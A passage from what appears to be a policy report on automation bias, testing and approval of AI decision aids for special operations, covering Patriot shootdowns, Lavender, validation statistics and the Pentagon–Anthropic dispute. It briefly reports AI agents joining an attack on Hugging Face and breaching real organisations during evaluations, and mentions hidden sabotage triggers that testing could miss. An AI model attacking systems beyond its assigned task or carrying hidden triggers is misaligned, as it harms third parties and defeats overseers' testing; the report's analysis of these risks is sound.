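Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, an estimated 20 per cent of answers changed among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence about experts is thin, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

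People were also about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

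In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

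Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion the much more common problem. That figure is probably too high. It is meant to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and the paper counts 516 of these for cadets. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with an AI adviser in 44 per cent of them, would have played about 519 easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The count therefore seems to include many people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

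The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying more on a tested adviser would be sensible if the description were true, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others. An operator could similarly be misled by a field tool's "tested" label if the tests took place in a different kind of terrain.

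### Whether cadets can stand in for operators

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The cadets' results suggest that the groups do differ, though the cause is uncertain. The cadets had more training and knew more about AI, but they also took the test three years later and received a little course credit.

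Experienced operators may differ from cadets too. They should be better at recognising a rifle, which gives them good reason to trust their own eyes. They would also use the same tool for months, and a 12-minute survey can't build the trust that comes from long use. No participant was in danger, and the experiments did not test fatigue or rank. They also could not measure errors of omission, because participants always had an aircraft to identify.

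Other surveys of military personnel mostly measure attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Lushenko and Sparrow in which some military groups trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use. Opinions about a tool given in a classroom may be a poor guide to how people use it when they have one minute to decide.

Together, the two experiments provide good evidence that people sometimes give up a right answer for a machine's wrong one, and moderate evidence that cadets do so less than other young adults. They provide little evidence of how often a special operations team would do so before a raid.

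### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crews were trained, had real authority and used a system their service had operated for almost 20 years. Patriot's radar and software detect aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide interceptors towards them. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two against friendly aircraft killed three aircrew.

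The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait at 02:48 on 23 March. As the jet began its descent, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the Patriot battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

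The crew sent the aircraft an electronic query and got no reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without alerting the two men on board. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the jet's path changed.

The battery was in a similar position to a special operations team with a weak communications link. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Its crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area and lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used.

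The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown concluded that a working transponder would have prevented it, so Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* goes too far in arguing that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause it. But the crew that fired had little besides the software to go on. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

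Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, radio interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F-18.

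People approved the launch in the Tornado case because of a wrong label. The man whose order caused the F-18 launch gave it without realising its effect, and an Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

Patriot crews were poorly trained. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but crew training never covered this. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It drilled them in routines instead of judgement, and often put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

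False alarms were very likely in this setting. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the same 30 days as the nine missile attacks. With some 60 Patriot units watching the sky, there may have been millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be fatal.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the units engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or loss of life. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so Hawley thought this put Patriot out of action, but luckily no more missiles came.

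The Navy gives its Aegis crews more choice over automation than Patriot crews had, since Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* explains that Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic rules, such as one that queries every aircraft within a chosen area. This lets a crew automate the tasks that software does well, but it does not guarantee that the crew will avoid mistakes, because the Vincennes also carried Aegis.

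### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Lavender, the Israeli system mentioned earlier, raises a different problem because its reviewers worked far from the people they were judging. It ran centrally, and its risk scores rated whether a person belonged to an armed group, not what the person would do next. The case is therefore relevant to human review but is not evidence about software that a team carries or about intent prediction.

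In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an account based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that the army knew this when it approved wide use of the system's lists. Some reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

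The public record is inconclusive. The officers had direct knowledge but were anonymous, and the military has an interest in defending itself. If Kahn and colleagues are right, an important human decision came before any reviewer saw a name, when somebody set the minimum score.

If the press account is right, the review could have caught very few errors. Suppose the software lists 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, four of whom are women. Checking each target's sex would remove those four and leave 96 mistakes. One reviewer would finish the list in under six hours at 20 seconds a name, but would need 500 hours at half an hour a name.

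### When "a human decides" means very little

An organization can comply on paper with a rule that a human must decide, even when that person has no real influence on the result. For about 20 years, American policy required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term. Officials claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

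To exercise real judgement, operators need to know what evidence the software used, what mistakes it tends to make and what their own response will set in motion. The tactical director in the F-18 case did not know or remember what his response would set in motion. Pilots of the Boeing 737 Max faced a similar problem. According to CSET, Boeing added software to the aircraft without properly explaining the change to pilots, who then did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Two crashes killed 346 people.

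The operator also needs time to check a source other than the software. A minute may be enough to call an informed colleague, but that time doesn't help if the link is down or the colleague is looking at the same software label. The time he needs therefore depends on what he can check.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to reject the machine's advice. The software may allow this while superiors make it difficult, for example by demanding a written justification for every rejection but none for an approval. A command could record how often reviewers reject advice. If a reviewer approves all 1,000 names on a list known to be 10 per cent wrong, the review is not catching errors.

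An operator can do little about most of this once he has the device. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by then. Ding supports the point with a study of military aviation accidents, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety came at the concept stage. He also quotes Hawley's description of an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

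### Six words in an earpiece

Suppose the team has left the hillside and is approaching the compound wall. A voice in the leader's earpiece says, "Two guards, east gate. Go west." The message takes just over two seconds at normal speaking speed.

The leader must make the decision with very little information. He does not know whether the software detected a rifle or inferred "guards" from the men's routine, and he can't inspect the image without taking his eyes off the compound and lighting up a screen. The recommendation also tells him where to go without explaining why the west side is safer.

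A better message would be, "Two people, east gate. One long object, rifle or tool. Image four minutes old." It takes less than six seconds and gives him what the software detected, how old the picture is and what is still in doubt. He could then ask the teammate with the long-lens camera what he sees at the gate, without mentioning guards or rifles. That might take another 15 seconds.

Silence can also mislead an operator. If the software has announced everyone in the yard, he may assume the roof is empty when the drone can't see it. The software should therefore report "roof not visible" as well as what it finds.

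If a man at the gate suddenly raises the object, the leader has no time for any of this. The command could limit the tool to reporting positions during the final approach, and decide before the team sets off what the leader will do if he is unsure. The leader would lose some possible help at the most dangerous moment, but he would have had no way to check it.

Probasco and colleagues warn that an all-purpose conversational "battle buddy" encourages users to think of it as a human companion and to give it tasks it has not been tested on. A tool that correctly counts the people in a yard may sound equally confident when the leader asks whether they will surrender.

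### Remedies and the time they take

On-screen reminders to pay attention take almost no time, but the evidence that they work is weak. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and checks to its driver-assistance software. CSET reports that it was unclear whether the changes worked, and that the American road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

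Writing down one's own judgement before seeing the machine's is more promising. It gives a person something to compare with the advice and makes a change of mind visible. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, and some participants still switched to wrong answers. Nobody saw the advice first, so the experiments didn't measure how much the precaution helped. Writing an answer down may also make people cling to it when it is wrong. A simple identification took up to 10 seconds in the experiments, but a note on who is probably in the compound might take a minute, which the team has on the hillside but not at the gate.

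Indirect evidence supports showing operators rival explanations. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A tablet that displays "rifle, because long and dark" may only make a wrong label more persuasive, while "Rifle or shovel: look for a sling" gives the operator something to check. Reading the message and looking again might take 20 seconds, or six minutes if the drone has to make another pass.

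Instructors can also plant machine errors in training. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews practise on confusing scenarios that include surprises. For a special operations team, an instructor might falsify 10 of every 100 labels, so that trainees saw more mistakes in a day than in a month of normal use. The instructor should also count how often trainees reject correct labels, because too many planted errors could teach them to ignore the tool. This takes up training days but adds no time to the mission.

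After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training course and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army had not made the courses much longer, and it still reassigned people before they became expert. This suggests that a few added lessons are not enough, but it doesn't show what a longer course would achieve.

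The case for practising without the tool rests mostly on evidence that unused skills fade. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. CSET describes similar worries about airline pilots after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice caused the autopilot to shut off and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Neither case shows whether regular manual practice would have prevented the accident, and Hawley warns that it is difficult to prepare people for extreme situations in simulators.

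Special operations teams have a stronger reason than most to practise without their tablets, which can run out of power or break in a fall. A team that left its tablets behind in one exercise out of four would lose a quarter of its practice with them, but its command could compare the two kinds of exercise to find out whether the software improved the team's decisions.

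## Testing and approval before use

Before a team takes a predictive decision aid on a mission, its command needs to know that the forecasts are right often enough for the decision they will inform. It also needs to know that people decide better with the tool than without it, because an accurate forecast does not help if it arrives late or the operator misreads it.

Testers have to define what counts as a failure before they start. Suppose a tablet shows a 60 per cent chance that a car will leave the compound before dawn, and the car stays. The forecast may still have been sound, since the car should stay in 40 per cent of such cases. A recommendation is easier to score. If the tablet recommends entering by the west wall and four guards are waiting behind it, most commanders would call that a failure.

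### Two definitions of validation

Validation means showing that a system is accurate enough for its intended use. Kott and Milks could find no rigorous definition of the term for software that combines reports from several sources, so they compared two of their own. The first sets the software's estimate against the truth:

P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

S is the true situation, such as where the guards are, and S′ is the software's estimate of it. δ is the largest acceptable error, and θ is the lowest acceptable probability that the error is below δ. If a command set δ at 50 metres and θ at 90 per cent, the software would pass when more than 90 per cent of its estimates were less than 50 metres off.

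Kott and Milks reject this definition because the software has no direct access to the true situation. The enemy hides or fakes part of it, and the software works from what sensors and observers can report of the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software places 95 per cent of guards within 50 metres when they walk in front of a good thermal camera, but only 40 per cent when they stay under a roof and leave a radio switched on next door. The same software would pass the first test and fail the second, and a developer could get a pass by choosing a clumsy enemy or an unusually good camera.

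The second definition compares the software with an accepted standard, such as human experts or an older system, working from the same reports. S″ is the standard's estimate, and ϑ is again a minimum probability:

P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > ϑ

The software passes if its error is likely to be no greater than the standard's. A cunning enemy will usually mislead both, so the difference between their errors should vary less from one enemy to another than the software's error alone.

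This argument relies on the software's estimates staying within some fixed distance of the experts', whatever the enemy does. If that distance is 20 metres, the software's errors and the experts' can't differ by more than 20 metres. But some tricks work on only one of them. Zebra stripes on a truck might fool a detector but not a person, so software that matched the experts on plain trucks could do much worse than they do on striped ones. The second test therefore still depends on what the enemy does, though less than the first.

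The test also doesn't establish whether the analysts are accurate enough to serve as the standard. If they misplace the bomb maker by 300 metres and the software by 250, the software passes and the team still raids the wrong house. The test also ignores the size of the errors. With ϑ set at 80 per cent, software could pass by being one metre closer than the analysts in 85 per cent of cases and a kilometre further off in the rest.

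DARPA's RAID experiments, which Kott and Milks offer as an example, did not quite measure how often RAID would have beaten the human staff on the same problem. RAID and the staff worked in separate games, so they never estimated the same moment of the same battle.

A command should use both definitions. Tests based on the first can show whether the software is accurate enough for a raid, if they are repeated with several kinds of enemy and sensor. Tests based on the second can show whether the software is worth carrying.

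### 299 trials without a failure

Suppose a command wants to claim that a tool fails on fewer than 1 per cent of missions. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of completing n independent missions without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. To make the claim with 95 per cent confidence, the command needs enough missions to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

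That requires 299 trials with no failures, or 473 if one trial fails. The number needed rises sharply as the claim becomes stricter.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 |
| Less than 5% | 59 |
| Less than 1% | 299 |
| Less than 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even a tool that failed on 0.5 per cent of missions, half the permitted rate, would probably not pass the test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 missions without a failure.

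Realistic trials are scarce. Each RAID experiment took about four weeks, including installation and training, and consisted of 20 to 30 games, half of them with RAID. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 per cent would have required 299 RAID games without a failure. The researchers ran an experiment roughly every six months, so that many games would have taken 10 to 15 years. One experiment could supply at most 15 RAID games, which, even without a failure, would show only that the rate was below about 18 per cent at the same confidence. The researchers changed the software between experiments, so they couldn't simply have combined the results.

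More data from each game would not solve the problem. RAID logged an estimate every minute, about 120 in a two-hour game, but if the software put a fighter in the wrong house, it would probably still put him there a minute later. Games against the same five or six players in the same simulated city also resemble one another more than real missions would.

Testers must also be clear about what they are counting. If a tool fails on 1 per cent of forecasts and makes ten independent forecasts in a night, it has almost a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once. A command that wanted to support the 1 per cent claim separately for city and desert, by day and by night, would need 1,196 trials.

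One RAID experiment could have supplied the 29 trials in the first row if every game had used the software. Knowing only that the failure rate is below 10 per cent may be enough for a tool that suggests where to point the camera, but it's a poor basis for telling a team which door to break down.

### What an update does to the claim

The trials are evidence only about the software version tested. Strictly speaking, when a developer installs another version, the count of trials restarts from zero, because even compressing a model can change many of its answers.

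Engineers can save some work by running recorded cases through the old and new versions of a system and examining every answer that changed. This works better for a detector, which can process the same pictures twice, than for a tool that recommends actions. Different advice would have changed the course of the battle, and the recordings can't show what would have happened.

Rapid deployment makes the problem worse. Kott and Milks's players completed two or three games a day, so 299 games would take them 100 to 150 days even if every game used the software. The AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued in January 2026 aims to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. At three games a day, testers could play 90 games in that time. If the software didn't fail in any of them, the testers could claim a failure rate below about 3.3 per cent.

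SOCOM asked for both self-retraining models and tools to validate and monitor models in its 2025 wish list, according to DefenseScoop. It would need those tools because a tablet that retrained its model every night would run an untested version the next day. SOCOM could instead let devices collect examples in the field and test each retrained model before sending it out, but teams would then have outdated models for longer.

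Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. In its February 2026 notice, USSOCOM proposed that developers run many simulated variations of a situation before formal testing begins, and set a "stretch goal" of validating AI models completely in a virtual environment. A computer might run 299 missions overnight, which would be a good way to find crashes or test how the software performs after losing a camera, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to simulated guards.

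### Who approves a tool

Several American officials approve different aspects of a decision aid, but no single office certifies that it gives good advice. SOCOM makes many of the decisions itself because Congress gave it the power to develop and buy equipment peculiar to special operations.

USSOCOM's notice sets out a fast acquisition process. A company sends a white paper in response to a specific call from the command, gives a demonstration unless the command skips that step, and then submits a detailed proposal. The command can also use prototype agreements that fall outside the normal procurement rules. A successful prototype can move into production more quickly, so a lot depends on what evidence the command accepts as success. One of its acquisition offices already manages all its established programmes under a Pentagon software policy that favours frequent small releases. This helps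 developers fix faults, but each release raises the question of how much to retest.

Field experiments let operators try a product early. MeriTalk describes them as a chance for developers and operational personnel to assess how a technology could support missions. SOCOM planned a five-day experiment with agentic AI for April 2026. If it ran three two-hour missions a day, it would produce 15 trials, which could expose a bad tool but would be too few to show that a good one rarely fails.

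Testers also have to check whether AI agents stay within their assigned task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Security officials decide separately whether software may run on a military network. One detailed example comes from a court dispute over Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude then received high-level cloud security authorisations for unclassified work. These approvals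 concern the protection of information and don't show whether a forecast about a guard is right.

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. This is close to Kott and Milks's second definition and has the same weakness, because matching a person's written answer does not show that either answer is correct.

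Operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions, is the closest to what the hillside team needs. In 1983 Congress created an independent Pentagon office to oversee this testing for major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, in a memo that called some of its functions redundant. The direct effect on special operations software may be small, because a tablet app would often have been too small a programme for the office to oversee. But the office also wrote guidance on testing AI that smaller programmes could use, and it now has far fewer people to keep that guidance current.

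### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, sets rules for autonomy in weapons. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily mean approving each shot. The directive also requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and further evaluation when their software changes.

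Whether a decision aid falls under the directive depends mainly on its connection to a weapon.

| Software | Position under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Tablet app that counts people or forecasts that guards will fight | Outside, because it is not part of a weapon |
| Separate program that ranks people or buildings as possible targets | Probably outside, unless it forms part of a weapon system |
| Software that helps a drone attack only the target its operator chose | Covered as a semi-autonomous weapon, but normally exempt from senior review |
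| Software that lets a drone choose and attack targets after launch | Covered as an autonomous weapon, with senior review unless an exemption applies |

Senior officials responsible for policy and for research or acquisition, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles from sudden attacks.

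The directive thus leaves out most of the tools that a special operations team might use to decide on a raid. If the tablet mislabels a shovel as a rifle and an operator fires, no senior panel would have had to review the software, because a person selected the target and used an ordinary weapon. The law of armed conflict and general rules on buying and testing software still apply to such tools.

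The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive, and to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework could matter more to a field team, because it applies to models whether or not they are part of a weapon.

The January 2026 strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned models (those that don't reliably do what their users intend), and directs officials to remove obstacles to faster use, including testing and certification. The argument has some force if an adversary is fielding useful tools sooner, but it is much weaker for a tool whose forecasts nobody has compared with what people did, since fielding it early might only spread its mistakes. The section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" also requires every contract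 for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That clause led to a public dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

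In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, and asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

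The Pentagon held that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. The worry about delay is reasonable, since a team outside a compound can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

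On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

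Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

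Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Her ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing that designation and the related measures.

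The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. That case turned on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read this to require no hostile intent, and thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not touch the model afterwards. The majority also found that the measure responded to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply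 chain risk* (2026) reported.

The courts also seem to have read some of the evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin noted that in a similar incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to a use of Claude that one of his executives had questioned.

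Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts may help Anthropic.

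For now, one designation is blocked and the other remains in force. The Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, but they don't have to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing, according to Mondaq. The Pentagon has turned to Google, OpenAI and SpaceX instead, AP reported. In its notice, USSOCOM favours open designs that let it change suppliers. Such designs make a replacement model easier to install, but a decision aid built on Claude would still need new tests with its successor because replacing a model affects safety.

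### Suppliers as a check on use

Anthropic had little power to enforce its limits. Lin's ruling records that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The limits were promises in a contract. If a disconnected team had broken them, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

The two disputed limits would not have covered most decision aids. Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. A tool that used Claude and wrongly identified a farmer as a guard to the hillside team would probably have complied with those terms, as long as a person decided whether to shoot. The military's own testers would still have to catch that kind of mistake even if Anthropic won completely in court.

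Training gives a supplier more direct influence, because a model can learn to refuse certain requests wherever it runs. The Pentagon fears a refusal in the middle of an operation, and testers could measure that risk. They could put 299 realistic requests to the exact version that a team would carry and count the refusals. If there were none, and the requests resembled those of real missions, the command could claim a refusal rate below 1 per cent.

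Tests offer less assurance against deliberate sabotage. A hidden fault triggered only by a rare phrase could easily go undetected in 299 trials, or several thousand. Michael's concern about software that nobody can fully inspect is therefore sound, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin found nothing in its records to explain why testing before deployment would be inadequate for Claude in particular.

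Suppliers may be more useful for providing evidence about their models than for restricting how they are used. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of how Claude behaves, including its "edge cases, and failure modes", and few outsiders can know a model as well as its developers. The Pentagon could require suppliers to disclose such weaknesses without giving them a veto over operations. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals ruling may let the government exclude domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that fears exclusion has a reason not to disclose a weakness, and the team using its software would then have to discover it on a mission.

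## Legal responsibility and scrutiny after a mistake

If a team shoots the wrong man because of a software fault it didn't know about, investigators have to decide whether anyone broke the law. An honest mistake is often not a crime. Under the law of armed conflict (the treaties and customs that govern fighting), responsibility depends on what people could reasonably have known at the time and how hard they tried to find out.

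### What attackers must check

Under the rule of distinction, troops may attack enemy fighters and military objects, but not civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids commanders to launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons that endanger fewer civilians and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Human Rights Watch treats the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target as customary law. The duty therefore binds the United States, even though it has never ratified the 1977 treaty that spells it out.

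Better equipment can make more checks feasible. A team leader who could have sent headquarters a picture in under a second will struggle to explain why he didn't ask what the man was holding. If software saved him 26 minutes, he will also find it harder to argue that he had no time for a second look.

The law sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. The 1977 treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. If a well-calibrated tablet rated each of 100 men as 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, a team that shot them all would kill about ten civilians.

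A proportionality judgment depends on a count of the people nearby. If a drone detects two people in the yard but misses six children asleep indoors, a leader who enters "2" as the expected number of people at risk is using the wrong figure, however carefully he weighs it.

### Two meanings of "hostile intent"

A forecast that someone will fight does not make him a lawful target, and a forecast that he won't does not protect him.

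| Person at the compound | Forecast | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb maker from an enemy armed group, asleep | Will not fight | Troops may attack him, after weighing the harm to others |
| A farmer with a rifle by his bed | Will fight if strangers break in | A civilian, and troops may not attack him because of the forecast |
| The same farmer, aiming at a soldier | Will fire | The soldier may shoot in self-defence |

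The first case depends on whether the man belongs to the armed group. The United States defines membership more broadly than the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which would limit it to people with a continuous fighting role. Neither definition is based on a software prediction of what the man will do that night.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules of engagement also give "hostile intent" a specific meaning for self-defence, which is the threat of imminent use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they are protecting. Service members of any rank may judge from the facts they have that such a threat exists, and may then use force. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

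That last point means a forecast can mislead. The farmer poses no threat until somebody breaks in, so a prediction that he would resist could justify bringing more troops or calling to him from outside, but not shooting him through a window. But a leader who sees "hostile intent: 89%" might mistake it for the legal judgement he is supposed to make himself. A label such as "likely to fight if you enter" would make that mistake less likely.

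### One raid and six people

Suppose the team raids the compound and an operator shoots a farmer who is lifting a shovel. The bomb maker was never there. The tablet had labelled the shovel "rifle" and put the chance of hostility at 89 per cent. An intelligence analyst had copied the base rate used for that figure from another district, and with the correct rate the tablet would have shown 15 per cent. The developer had warned an acquisition official, who did not pass the warning on, that the detector confused tools with rifles. The team leader had satellite time but did not use it, and the commander who approved the raid never asked where the 89 per cent came from.

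American prosecutors would use the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes some careless killings as well as deliberate ones. It also punishes dereliction, the neglect of a duty that a person knew or should have known about. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined the court, but the court can claim jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory.

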